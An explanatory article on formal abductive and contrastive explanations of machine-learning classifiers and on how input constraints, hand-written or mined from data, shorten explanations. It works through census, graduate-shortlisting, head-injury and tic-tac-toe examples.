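# Input constraints in formal explanations of machine-learning models: why unrealistic inputs distort explanations and how learned constraints help

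## What a formal explanation is, and why it considers every possible input

A formal explanation of a machine-learning model's decision is a set of feature values from the input that provably guarantees the decision. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and the explanation is a low income and no collateral. Then the model rejects every application with those two values, whatever the applicant's age, job or savings. Formal explanations are part of explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the decisions of opaque models understandable to people. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, dates them to 2018 and 2019, when researchers proposed them as a rigorous alternative to heuristic explainers. The best known heuristic explainers, LIME, SHAP and Anchor, feed a model sampled inputs and infer from its outputs which features matter. They work with almost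 any model but don't prove anything about how it behaves.

A proof normally has to cover every combination of feature values, including some that never occur, such as an elephant with wings or a wife who has never married. Such inputs can distort an explanation. One remedy is to add input constraints, which are logical conditions that every realistic input should satisfy, such as "all wives are married". A proof that assumes these constraints can skip the inputs that violate them. Constraints can come from people who know the subject or from algorithms that search a dataset for rules without exceptions.

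### "Why?" and "why not?"

A classifier $\kappa$ is a function that assigns a class to every input. An input gives each feature a value from its domain, the set of values that feature may take. The feature space $\mathbb{F}$ is the set of all combinations of those values, whether or not they can occur. An instance $v$ is one such combination, usually the one whose prediction $c = \kappa(v)$ somebody wants to understand.

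Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, illustrate the definitions with a small classifier for *adult*, a public dataset of census records. The task is to predict whether a person's income reaches 50,000 dollars. Their simplified version has six features: education, marital status, occupation, relationship (roughly, the person's place in the household), sex and weekly working hours. The classifier is a decision list, a series of rules in which the first one that applies settles the prediction:

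1. If Status is Married, predict high income.
2. Otherwise, if Sex is Male and Relationship is not Husband, predict low income.
3. Otherwise, predict high income.

The instance is a separated man who dropped out of school, works at most 40 hours a week in a service job, and is listed as "not in family" under relationship. Rule 2 applies to him, so the prediction is low income. Even in this toy problem, the six sample records that Yu and colleagues print contain four levels of education, three marital statuses, four occupations, four relationships, two sexes and three bands of working hours, which can be combined into 1,152 different inputs.

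An abductive explanation, or AXp, answers the question of why the classifier made its prediction. It is a set $X$ of features such that fixing them at the instance's values guarantees the class:

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

This means that every input that matches the instance on the features in $X$ gets the same prediction. For $X$ to be an AXp, removing any one feature must also break this guarantee. A set that gives the guarantee but may contain unnecessary features is a weak AXp. Papers also call an AXp a "prime-implicant explanation", a term from the theory of logical functions, or a "sufficient reason", a term from Darwiche and Hirth's *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020).

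For the separated man, the only AXp is {Status, Relationship, Sex}. The classifier predicts low income for any separated man outside a family, whatever his education, occupation and hours. Of the 1,152 combinations counted above, 48 have those three values, and the classifier predicts low income for all 48.

A contrastive explanation, or CXp, answers the question of why the classifier did not predict something else. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, gave the formal definition. A CXp is a set $Y$ of features that can change the prediction if they alone are free to vary:

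$$\exists x \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c$$

Here too, the set must not contain any superfluous features. The separated man has three CXps, each with a single feature. Changing Status to Married makes rule 1 apply. Changing Sex to Female, or Relationship to Husband, stops rule 2 from applying, so rule 3 applies instead. In all three cases the prediction becomes high income.

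An AXp requires the prediction to stay the same for every input that shares the listed feature values, whereas a CXp requires only one change to the listed features that flips the prediction. {Status} is a CXp because changing the status to Married flips the prediction, even though changing it to Never-Married does not.

### Finding an explanation by dropping features

Checking a "for all" condition by listing every input is infeasible once there are more than a few dozen features. The alternative is to look for a counterexample, an input that agrees with the instance on the features in $X$ but gets a different prediction. If none exists, $X$ guarantees the prediction. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes this approach in detail.

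Whether a counterexample exists is a question for a reasoner, a general-purpose solver. A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, and a MaxSAT solver looks for the assignment that satisfies as many of the formula's parts as possible. SMT solvers add arithmetic, and MILP (mixed-integer linear programming) solvers handle linear inequalities over whole and real numbers. Someone first has to translate the classifier into the solver's language. For the decision list the translation is short, because the prediction is high exactly when

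Status = Married, or Sex ≠ Male, or Relationship = Husband.

The search for an AXp then starts from the whole instance, which trivially guarantees its own prediction. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) describes a procedure that frees the features from their values one at a time, with the reasoner searching for a counterexample after each change. If there is none, the feature isn't needed and stays free; otherwise, the procedure restores its value. For the separated man, the procedure runs as follows.

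| Feature released | Counterexample | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Education | none | drop |
| Status | a married man, not in family | keep |
| Occupation | none | drop |
| Relationship | a separated husband | keep |
| Sex | a separated woman, not in family | keep |
| Hours | none | drop |

Checking six features takes six calls to the reasoner. One pass is enough because releasing more features can only add counterexamples. The reasoner found that status was needed while four other features were still fixed, so status must still be needed after some of those four are released.

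The result can depend on the order in which the procedure tries to drop features. The 2018 paper gives a model that takes two whole numbers and returns class 1 unless both are zero or less. For the input (3, 2), either number alone guarantees class 1, so there are two AXps, and the procedure finds the one containing the number it tries to drop second. The procedure may also miss the AXp with the fewest features, because an AXp is minimal only in the sense that no feature can be removed from it, and a different set might be smaller. Finding the smallest AXp is much harder and can take exponentially many calls, so most work uses the weaker kind of minimality.

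The same method finds CXps. Changing the features in $Y$ can change the prediction exactly when fixing the features outside $Y$ does not guarantee it, so the reasoner runs the same check, but this time a counterexample must exist. The search starts with every feature free and fixes them one at a time, leaving a feature free if fixing it would rule out every remaining counterexample. In the table's order, a separated woman is still a counterexample after Education, Status, Occupation and Relationship are fixed. Fixing Sex as well would leave no counterexample, so Sex stays free and the resulting CXp is {Sex}.

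How hard it is to compute a single AXp depends on the classifier. It is easy for decision trees, and hard in theory but usually manageable in practice for decision lists and random forests. For all but small neural networks, it has been difficult from the start.

### How the two kinds of explanation constrain each other

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved in the 2020 paper that AXps and CXps determine each other. Every AXp is a minimal hitting set of the CXps, meaning that it shares at least one feature with every CXp and would no longer do so if any feature were removed from it. Every CXp is likewise a minimal hitting set of the AXps. The proof builds on Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

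An AXp must share at least one feature with every CXp. If it shared none with some CXp, all the features in that CXp would be free to change while the AXp's features stayed fixed. The change that the CXp describes would then flip the prediction, which the AXp rules out by definition.

The separated man's CXps are {Status}, {Relationship} and {Sex}. An AXp must include a feature from every CXp, so his only AXp contains all three features. The model with two numbers shows the opposite pattern. For the input (3, 2), each number alone is an AXp, and the only CXp contains both, because both must fall to zero or below before the class changes.

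Duality lets algorithms list all explanations of both kinds by using each kind to find the other. It also means that a defect in the CXps affects the AXps. Even if a CXp depends on an input that could never occur, every AXp must include at least one feature from that CXp.

### The trouble with impossible inputs

This happens in the census example, where the CXp {Relationship} relies on a separated husband. Every husband in the sample records has the status Married rather than Separated, so the combination contradicts itself. {Status} is also doubtful because it relies on a married man who is not in a family, which Yu and colleagues rule out with a constraint. Only {Sex} leads to an ordinary person, a separated woman living outside a family.

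This distorts explanations in two ways. First, some CXps rest on impossible inputs, so they are useless as advice or as an account of why this man didn't get the other prediction. Second, AXps become too long. The man's AXp includes relationship only because the separated husband is a counterexample. Among separated men who are not husbands, status and sex already determine the prediction, so the reader has to take in a third condition that excludes no real person.

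The impossible part of a feature space can be large. In the toy problem, if husbands are always married men and wives are always married women, 480 of the 1,152 combinations cannot occur. Constraints involving education or work could rule out more.

Marques-Silva raises the criticism in both surveys. The 2022 survey says most work in the field makes the critical assumption that "all inputs are possible (and equally likely)", and illustrates it with an animal classifier that has one feature for the animal's order and another for whether it has wings. A winged member of Proboscidea, the order of elephants, should be ruled out as an input, while a winged member of Chiroptera, the bats, is normal. A standard formal explanation allows both. The 2024 survey more mildly lists as "one possible criticism" that the definition admits every point in feature space, even though in many situations some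 of those points are clearly unrealistic.

Others have complained mainly about the length of explanations. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) notes that logical methods guarantee the prediction for every example an explanation describes, but that absolute certainty often requires many features. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports a common objection that explanations which must hold over entire domains can become excessively large or uninformative. Impossible inputs account for only part of this length, because a rare but genuine exception also forces a feature into an AXp, and no accurate constraint can remove that feature.

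### Possible, not equally likely

The definitions of an AXp and a CXp assume only that every combination of feature values is possible. The "for all" in the first and the "there exists" in the second involve no probabilities. Many papers nevertheless describe this assumption in terms of probability, which is misleading. Yu and colleagues write that formal approaches take features to be "independent and uniformly distributed", and *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) refers to a uniform distribution over the inputs. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) is more accurate in listing, as one of the field's challenges, that formal explanations ignore input distributions.

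The confusion probably arises because the definition can also be stated in terms of probability. Marques-Silva's 2024 survey assumes uniform and independent features in order to compute averages, and then writes the condition for an AXp in two ways: the prediction holds for all matching inputs, or it holds with probability 1. Bassan and colleagues similarly recover the classical definition from a probabilistic one by setting the required probability to 1. At that setting, it no longer matters how likely an input is, only whether its probability is zero. Suppose one separated man in a million were recorded as a husband. Status and sex would then give the low-income prediction with probability 0.999999, so Relationship would have to stay in the AXp. The same would be true if the figure were one in four, and Relationship could be dropped only if the figure were exactly zero.

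Uniformity becomes a real assumption when a guarantee of, say, 95 per cent is wanted, because it then matters how many inputs keep the prediction and how many change it. "Independent" is more accurate than "uniform", if it means that no value of one feature excludes any value of another. Yu and colleagues make this point when they describe CXps as correct only if every combination of feature values is possible. Their subsequent remark about uniform values adds nothing.

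Formal explanations treat impossible inputs as possible, and a list of things that cannot happen is enough to fix this. An estimate of how common each input is, which is hard to get, would be needed if the problem were that they treated inputs as equally likely.

### The case for covering every input

Impossible inputs are worth including because a guarantee over the whole feature space holds for any input the classifier can receive, including ones nobody foresaw. A proof restricted to part of that space doesn't provide this guarantee.

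A separated husband cannot exist as a person, but he can exist as a record if a clerk updates the marital status and forgets the relationship, or if two databases are merged badly. The classifier will process this record like any other and predict high income. The explanation "low income, because he is a separated man" would therefore be false for this record. The longer AXp {Status, Relationship, Sex} would remain true, because it fixes Relationship to a value other than husband and so doesn't apply to this record.

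Populations also change after a model goes into use. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) addresses this for approximate explanations by specifying a set of shifts in the data and looking for the explanation that holds up best across them. An AXp over the full feature space doesn't need a list of shifts, because its proof already covers every point in that space. A constraint that was true of last year's data may not hold for new data, so an explanation that relies on it lacks this guarantee. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rules learned from known data may fail on parts of the feature space that the data do not reach.

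For anyone who must defend a system, I think the strongest reason to consider every possible input is that attackers have no reason to stick to realistic ones. An adversarial example is an input close to a given one that gets a different prediction, and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) shows that such examples are closely related to AXps and CXps.

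## Constraints known in advance: job applicants, head injuries and tic-tac-toe

People sometimes know in advance which inputs are impossible. For example, a university publishes its course prerequisites, a board game has rules, and software that converts categories into yes/no features follows a fixed scheme. Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, showed how formal explanations can use such knowledge. They had circulated the idea in a 2021 preprint, *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*. At about the same time, Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, gave the same definition while studying how hard explanations are to compute.

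### Leaving impossible inputs undefined

Gorji and Rubin hold that a classifier's outputs for impossible inputs should not affect the explanations for possible ones. Two classifiers that give the same output for every possible input should therefore have the same explanations for those inputs.

Ordinary AXps fail this test. Cooper and Marques-Silva imagine a medicine that doctors may prescribe to anyone with flu except pregnant women. A programmer could code this as "has flu and is not a pregnant woman" or as "has flu and is not pregnant". The two versions differ only for pregnant men. Alice has flu and is pregnant, so both versions refuse her the medicine. The ordinary AXp for the refusal is {pregnant, woman} under the first version and {pregnant} under the second, even though the two versions agree on every real patient.

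Gorji and Rubin's solution is to treat the classifier as a partial function, meaning a function that has no value for some inputs. Let $C(x)$ mean that the input $x$ satisfies all the input constraints. Then

$$\kappa_C(x) = \begin{cases} \kappa(x) & \text{if } C(x) \\ \text{undefined} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The idea comes from circuit design. Since the 1950s, engineers have simplified circuits by ignoring what a circuit would output for signals that never reach it.

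A constrained AXp is a set $X$ of features that guarantees the prediction over the allowed inputs,

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[C(x) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

and that loses this guarantee if any feature is removed. The only change from the ordinary definition is the condition $C(x)$. Without constraints, the two definitions coincide. Under the constraint that only women can be pregnant, Alice's explanation is {pregnant} for both versions of the rule.

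The instance being explained must satisfy the constraints. If all husbands are married, no allowed input is both separated and a husband, so those two values would "guarantee" both high income and low income. A record that contains such a mistake therefore has no meaningful constrained explanation.

### Shortlisting graduates

Gorji and Rubin illustrate the definition with a technology company that shortlists computer science graduates for interviews. The classifier has four yes/no features, one for each of the courses Logic, Probability, Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Knowledge Representation (KR), which is about storing facts in a form that machines can reason with. It shortlists graduates in two cases:

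- They took KR together with Logic or Probability.
- They took Probability and AI but not Logic.

The university has three enrolment rules. Every student must take Probability or Logic, AI requires Probability, and KR requires AI or Logic. These rules allow 9 of the 16 possible course combinations, and the classifier shortlists 5 of those 9.

For a graduate who took only Probability and AI, the procedure that drops features one at a time runs as follows, with and without the rules.

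| Feature released | Counterexample | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | took Logic, Probability and AI | keep | keep |
| KR | none | drop | drop |
| Probability | took only AI | keep | drop |
| AI | took only Probability | keep | keep |

The classifier rejects a graduate who took only AI, so the ordinary AXp must include Probability. But the enrolment rules don't let anyone take AI without Probability. Adding them as a constraint excludes that graduate and shortens the AXp from {no Logic, Probability, AI} to {no Logic, AI}. Readers who know the prerequisites can infer that anyone who took AI also took Probability.

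The same happens for all five of the possible graduates whom the classifier shortlists:

| Courses taken | Ordinary AXps | Constrained AXps |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, AI | {no Logic, Probability, AI} | {no Logic, AI} |
| Probability, AI, KR | {no Logic, Probability, AI}, {Probability, KR} | {no Logic, AI}, {KR} |
| Logic, KR | {Logic, KR} | {KR} |
| Logic, Probability, KR | {Logic, KR}, {Probability, KR} | {KR} |
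| all four | {Logic, KR}, {Probability, KR} | {KR} |

KR is enough by itself because the classifier rejects KR students only if they took neither Logic nor Probability, which the university doesn't allow.

### Why "implies" works and "and" does not

Constrained AXps don't need new software. Gorji and Rubin prove that they are exactly the ordinary AXps of a different function, which is true for an input when

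$$C(x) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

An "if–then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so this function is true for every impossible input. Fixing the features in $X$ makes the function true for all matching inputs if each one is either impossible or in class $c$, which is what the definition of a constrained AXp requires. Any tool that finds ordinary AXps can therefore find constrained ones. For a reasoner that searches for counterexamples, the only change is that a counterexample must also satisfy the constraints.

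Explanations are longest when the statement to be explained is "the input is possible *and* the classifier shortlists it", although this may seem more natural than using "implies". Every impossible input then counts as a rejection, and the explanation must include enough features to rule all of them out. If the constraints are ignored, an impossible input is a counterexample only when the classifier rejects it, and with "implies" it never is. Each additional counterexample can force another feature into the explanation but can never remove one.

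For the graduate who took Logic and KR, the constrained AXp is {KR} and the ordinary AXp is {Logic, KR}, but with "and" the explanation becomes {Logic, KR, no AI}. Not having taken AI didn't help this graduate get shortlisted. It appears in the explanation only because a graduate with Logic, KR and AI might lack Probability, which would make the record impossible.

### Why the shortest explanation never gets longer

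Every ordinary AXp of a possible instance contains a constrained AXp. The proof is short:

1. Take any ordinary AXp. Every input that matches the instance on its features gets the same prediction.
2. The allowed inputs are some of these inputs or all of them, so every allowed input that matches also gets the same prediction.
3. The set therefore gives the guarantee that a constrained AXp needs, although it may now contain unnecessary features.
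4. Drop unnecessary features one at a time until none are left. The result is a constrained AXp inside the original set.

If the shortest ordinary AXp has four features, the shortest constrained AXp has at most four, because the ordinary AXp contains a constrained one. Gorji and Rubin prove this for yes/no features, and Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, prove it for features with any finite number of values.

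A constraint can shrink an explanation from any number of features to one. Suppose a classifier accepts an input only if all of its $n$ features are true, and a constraint makes the other features true whenever the first one is. The ordinary AXp for an accepted input contains all $n$ features, but the first feature alone is a constrained AXp.

A constrained AXp need not lie inside an ordinary one, so constraints can also create new explanations, as they did in both of Gorji and Rubin's case studies.

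### Head injuries and one-hot encoding

In the first case study, the constraints come from data preparation. Many tools accept only yes/no features, so programmers convert a category such as age band into one yes/no feature for each possible value. This is called one-hot encoding, because exactly one of the new features is true, or "hot". Seven age bands become seven features with 128 combinations of true and false, of which only seven describe an age.

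Choi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests*, had already found that such constraints need "implies" rather than "and". Suppose a classifier accepts anything that is red or small, and that colour and size each have three values. Being red should be a sufficient explanation, but with "and" it is not, because the size features can still take any values, including ones that mark the object as both small and large. Gorji and Rubin extended this treatment from encodings to constraints of any kind.

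Gorji and Rubin took their data from CRASH, an international trial of corticosteroids for patients with head injuries. *Predictors of Outcome in Traumatic Brain Injury* (Zador, Sperrin and King, 2016) reports that the data cover 10,008 patients, 6,945 with complete records. Gorji and Rubin used the complete records and 11 variables. Five are categorical: age, eye opening, movement, speech and the reaction of the pupils. The other six are yes/no findings, mostly from brain scans. One-hot encoding turns the five categorical variables into 25 features with about 33.5 million combinations. Only 2,520 of these, roughly one in 13,000, could describe a patient.

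These constraints are safer to assume than facts about the world. A clerk can mistakenly record someone as both separated and a husband, but the encoding software will not put a patient in two age bands. As long as no value is missing, a proof that skips inputs that violate these constraints still covers every input the classifier will receive.

Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to predict whether a patient would recover well or with moderate disability within six months, rather than die or be severely disabled. The tree was right for 75.69 per cent of the test cases. Always predicting the better outcome would have been right for about 60 per cent of the 6,945 patients.

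They then explained a favourable prediction for a patient under 20 who does not open their eyes, makes incomprehensible sounds and "localises" pain (reaches towards its source). Both pupils react to light, but the scan shows signs of pressure on the brain.

| Explanation | Conditions | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Path through the tree | pupils react, localises pain, not 45–54, not 55 or over, eyes stay closed | 5 |
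| Ordinary AXp | pupils react, localises pain, not 45–54, not 55 or over | 4 |
| First constrained AXp | pupils react, localises pain, under 20 | 3 |
| Second constrained AXp | pupils react, localises pain, not 45–54, not 55 or over | 4 |

The tree checks eye opening on the way to this prediction, but the result doesn't depend on it, so even the ordinary AXp is shorter than the path. The constraints then allow "under 20" to replace two conditions about age. Without them, "under 20" is not enough, because the proof has to cover a patient who is both under 20 and over 55.

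The second constrained AXp is longer but covers everyone under 45. Gorji and Rubin report both, since their definition gives no reason to prefer a short explanation to a widely applicable one. Choi and colleagues' method would return only the longer one, because it expresses every condition as a list of excluded values and makes that list as short as possible. The explanation would have to fix all 25 encoded features if "and" replaced "implies".

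The preprint counts eight constrained AXps for this patient, but they have only two distinct meanings. For instance, "both pupils react" describes the same patients as "neither of the other two pupil categories applies". Gorji and Rubin treat two explanations as equivalent if they cover the same allowed inputs.

They also compared explanation lengths across 109,120 inputs. These are combinations of feature values rather than patients, so a rare combination counts as much as a common one. For 5,440 of them, about 5 per cent, no explanation has fewer than three features. Among these, the shortest explanation had the following lengths:

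| Features in the shortest explanation | Ordinary | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 56% |
| 4 | 29% | 37% |
| 5 | 44% | 7% |

The average falls from about 4.2 features to 3.5. The comparison leaves out the other 95 per cent of inputs, so it doesn't show how often constraints shortened an explanation overall.

### Tic-tac-toe: more explanations, but no longer

The second case study uses the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame* (1991), a dataset of all 958 boards on which a game can end if X moves first. Each of the nine cells has two yes/no features: whether it contains an X and whether it contains an O. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to recognise boards where X has three in a row, and it reached 93 per cent accuracy on test data. They explained its prediction for a board with X in all three cells of the top row and O in the two bottom corners.

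They tried two sets of constraints. The first allows at most one mark in each cell. The second adds that X starts and the players take turns, so X has either as many marks as O or one more. The preprint gives the number of AXps in each case. The AAAI version describes the same constraints but leaves out the totals of 11 and 46.

| Constraints | Boards allowed | AXps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262,144 | 8 |
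| At most one mark per cell | 19,683 | 11 |
| Also alternating turns | 6,046 | 46 |

The number rises even though the first constraint makes some explanations redundant. Four of the eight ordinary AXps list all three Xs in the top row along with several cells that have no O. One requires the top left cell both to contain an X and not to contain an O. Under the one-mark rule, a shorter explanation replaces all four, namely that X has the top row and there is no O in the middle of the bottom row.

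The other four ordinary AXps remain. Each consists only of cells without an O, such as the top left, top right, centre and bottom middle. Because a cell with an X can no longer hold an O, "X in the top left" can replace "no O in the top left". The four explanations allow exactly six such variants, which would bring the total to 11. "Under 20" replaced two conditions about age in the head-injury data in the same way.

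A constraint can increase the number of explanations because it links features, so a condition on one feature can replace a condition on another and create a new AXp. The length of the shortest explanation cannot rise, because the old AXps still guarantee the prediction, either as they are or after losing some features. The number can also fall when two ordinary AXps shrink to the same constrained one, as happened for the graduate who took all four courses.

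One of the 46 explanations under alternating turns includes no X, only blanks in the centre, middle right and bottom middle cells and an O in the bottom right. Gorji and Rubin interpret this explanation as correct because O cannot have won and the empty cells rule out a draw, so X must have won.

That argument works only for finished games, and the constraints don't require the game to be over. A board with one X in the top left, one O in the bottom right and nothing else satisfies both the constraints and the explanation, so the tree wrongly predicts that X has three in a row. The tree learned only from finished games, so the explanation is correct about the tree but not about tic-tac-toe. A constraint that the game has ended would have excluded this board.

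The explanation with X in the top row also reveals a flaw in the tree. Three Xs in the top row are enough to win, so the condition about the bottom middle cell should be unnecessary. The explanation needs that condition because the tree misclassifies at least one board with a winning top row, though perhaps only boards that could not occur in a real game.

### What the method requires

Gorji and Rubin's definition applies to any classifier with yes/no inputs and outputs, but they tested it only on small decision trees. They converted each tree into an ordered binary decision diagram, a graph that checks features in a fixed order until it reaches true or false. They built a second diagram for the constraints, combined the two using logical implication, and used an existing program to list the explanations. These diagrams can become very large for larger models. Numbers such as ages must first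 be divided into bands, and the choice of bands affects which explanations are possible.

Constraints may make explanations harder to compute even for a reasoner that avoids the diagrams. Cooper and Marques-Silva examine classifiers that accept an input when its score exceeds a threshold. If increasing a feature never lowers the score, finding an AXp for an acceptance is easy. It stays easy if, whenever two inputs satisfy the constraints, so does the input that takes the lower of their two values for each feature. "AI requires Probability" meets this condition. "Every student takes Probability or Logic" does not, because taking the lower values from a student who took only Probability and one who took only Logic gives a student who took neither.

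The method also depends on someone writing the constraints correctly. Gorji and Rubin assume that inputs violating the constraints never appear, so a single exception can make an explanation false. University regulations and one-hot encodings come with precise rules, but the tic-tac-toe example shows how easily a hand-written list can omit a rule. Few people could list every impossible combination in census or medical records, so later work searches the data for rules instead.

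## Learning the constraints from a dataset

Yu and colleagues (AAAI 2023) get constraints from data instead of from an expert. They search a dataset for if-then rules that no row breaks, such as "if Relationship is Husband, then Status is Married", and use these rules as input constraints. The search requires no domain knowledge, but it can also return rules that hold in the dataset only by coincidence.

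### Treating each feature value as a class

The method is easiest to follow on the six census records that Yu and colleagues print:

| Row | Education | Status | Occupation | Relationship | Sex | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High school | Married | Sales | Husband | Male | 40 to 45 |
| 2 | Bachelor's | Married | Sales | Wife | Female | up to 40 |
| 3 | Master's | Married | Professional | Wife | Female | over 45 |
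| 4 | Master's | Married | Professional | Wife | Female | up to 40 |
| 5 | Dropout | Separated | Service | Not in family | Male | up to 40 |
| 6 | Dropout | Never married | Blue-collar | Unmarried | Male | over 45 |

The table has no income column because the method first deletes the class column. A constraint should describe which people can exist, regardless of their income.

The next step is to pick a feature value, such as Relationship = Husband, and pretend that it is the class to predict. Row 1 belongs to this pretend class and the other five rows don't. An algorithm that learns classification rules can now look for conditions that fit row 1 and none of the others. "Married" is not enough, because it also fits the three wives, and "Male" also fits rows 5 and 6. Together they fit only row 1:

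If Status = Married and Sex = Male, then Relationship = Husband.

The rules can be shorter when Status = Married is the pretend class. "Husband" appears only in row 1 and "Wife" only in rows 2 to 4, so either condition alone implies that the person is married. The method repeats this for every value of every feature, which makes 20 pretend classes even in this small table.

### How a solver finds the shortest rules

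Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues (2021) originally designed the rule-learning algorithm, in *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets*, to build classifiers from unordered if-then rules. Its first stage lists candidate rules, and its second stage picks the smallest set of them that covers the data. Yu and colleagues use only the first stage.

That stage uses a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy all of the formula's hard clauses and satisfies as many of its soft clauses as it can.

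Here, each solution describes one rule. After one-hot encoding, every feature $r$ is a yes/no feature and has two variables. The variable $p_r$ is true if the rule requires feature $r$ to be true, and $n_r$ is true if the rule requires it to be false. If neither variable is true, the rule doesn't mention the feature. The hard clauses impose three requirements:

1. A rule cannot require a feature to be both true and false, so $\neg p_r \vee \neg n_r$ for every $r$.
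2. Every row $j$ outside the pretend class must fail at least one condition. If $v_{jr}$ is the row's value for feature $r$, this means

$$\bigvee_{r:\, v_{jr}=0} p_r \;\vee \bigvee_{r:\, v_{jr}=1} n_r$$

3. At least one row in the pretend class must meet all the conditions. Otherwise the solver could return conditions that no row meets.

The soft clauses are $\neg p_r$ and $\neg n_r$ for every feature. Satisfying one leaves a condition out of the rule, so satisfying as many as possible gives the rule with the fewest conditions. In the example, "Married" meets the second requirement for rows 5 and 6, and "Male" meets it for rows 2 to 4.

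The program finds the shortest rules first. After each solution, it adds a hard clause that forbids that solution and runs the solver again. Ignatiev and colleagues also compare each new rule with every earlier one and require it to fit at least one row that the earlier rule missed. Across 1,065 datasets, this requirement reduced the average number of rules from about 19,600 to 564.

Rejecting rules that fit no new rows does no harm when learning a classifier, because two rules that fit the same rows do the same job, but it can discard useful constraints. "If Education is High school, then Relationship is Husband" and "if Married and Male, then Husband" both fit only row 1, but as constraints they exclude very different people. The first excludes every woman whose education ended with high school, and the second excludes married men who are not listed as husbands. The solver finds the first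 rule earlier because it is shorter, and would then reject the second for adding no new row. Yu and colleagues describe this blocking as part of the method they adopt, yet they give the second rule as an example of its output, so it is unclear how strictly they apply it.

### One clause, several rules

"If A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B". The rule about married men is therefore equivalent to the clause

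Status ≠ Married, or Sex ≠ Male, or Relationship = Husband.

Any of the three parts can serve as the conclusion of a rule, with the opposites of the other two as its conditions:

- If Married and Male, then Husband.
- If Married and not Husband, then Female.
- If Male and not Husband, then not Married.

All three exclude the same inputs, namely married men who are not husbands. In general, a clause with $k$ parts can be read as $k$ different rules.

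Without a safeguard, the search would find the same constraint repeatedly. After learning a constraint with Husband as the pretend class, it would find an equivalent one when it reached Sex = Female. Yu and colleagues prevent this by giving the solver every clause found so far and blocking those clauses from later results. Unlike blocking rules that fit the same rows, this cannot lose a constraint, because the duplicates are logically identical. It also makes the search much faster.

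Even without duplicates, a large dataset can have many rules, so the method lets the user limit their length, their number or the running time. Yu and colleagues mostly limit rules to five conditions, which reduces the average number of rules per dataset from 2,116 to 1,964. Long rules tend to describe narrow groups, so they seldom help to shorten an explanation. In three of the four datasets that Yu and colleagues examined in detail, fewer than 11 per cent of the rules that did help were longer than the limit. In the fourth, on criminal reoffending, 26 to 29 per cent were.

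Including a rule that has exceptions is risky, but leaving out a rule is always safe. Without the rule, the proof has to cover more inputs, which may make an explanation longer but cannot make it false for an input it covered before.

### Support and confidence

Searching data for if-then rules is a well-established field called association-rule mining. It became known for analysing shopping baskets, where a typical rule says that people who buy one product also tend to buy another. Two numbers describe such a rule:

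$$\text{support}(A \rightarrow B) = \frac{\text{rows with } A \text{ and } B}{\text{all rows}} \qquad \text{confidence}(A \rightarrow B) = \frac{\text{rows with } A \text{ and } B}{\text{rows with } A}$$

Support measures how much of the data the rule describes, and confidence measures how often the rule is right when its condition is met. In the six census records:

| Rule | Support | Confidence |
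|---|---|---|
| If Wife, then Married | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| If Married, then Wife | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| If Husband, then Married | 1 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| If High school, then Husband | 1 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| If Female, then Wife | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |

A rule like the second, which has high support and is usually right, would be good enough for a shop. It would not work as an input constraint, because it would rule out all husbands. Constraints need a confidence of 100 per cent. Their support matters less mathematically, and one row is enough for the MaxSAT method.

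A rule that holds throughout the dataset is more likely to hold outside it if the rule has more support. Suppose that one in ten people who meet a rule's condition are exceptions to it. If a dataset contains five people who meet the condition, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of them is an exception. With fifty such people, the chance falls to about half a per cent. A search through many thousands of possible rules will therefore find many that have no exceptions in the dataset only because few rows meet their conditions.

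The last two rules in the table are coincidences of this kind. "If Female, then Wife" is a particular problem because, together with "if Wife, then Married", it excludes the separated woman who was the only realistic answer to why the separated man didn't get a high-income prediction. It also shortens "if Married and Female, then Wife", which Yu and colleagues give as an example of a rule that cannot be shortened. Their table is only an illustration, and the full census dataset would refute both rules. But a large dataset can still contain such coincidences about any group with few members, so learned constraints are most likely to be wrong about unusual people.

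### Speed, and a comparison with Eclat

Yu and colleagues tested their program on 24 public datasets. They divided numerical features into four, five or six intervals, which gave 62 versions of the datasets. A single dataset can therefore count up to three times in the averages.

The experiments used five-fold cross-validation, which means dividing each dataset into five parts, learning rules from four, checking them on the fifth, and repeating until each part has served as the unseen data. The search finished within 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 versions, even without a limit on rule length. The other three took up to 50 minutes.

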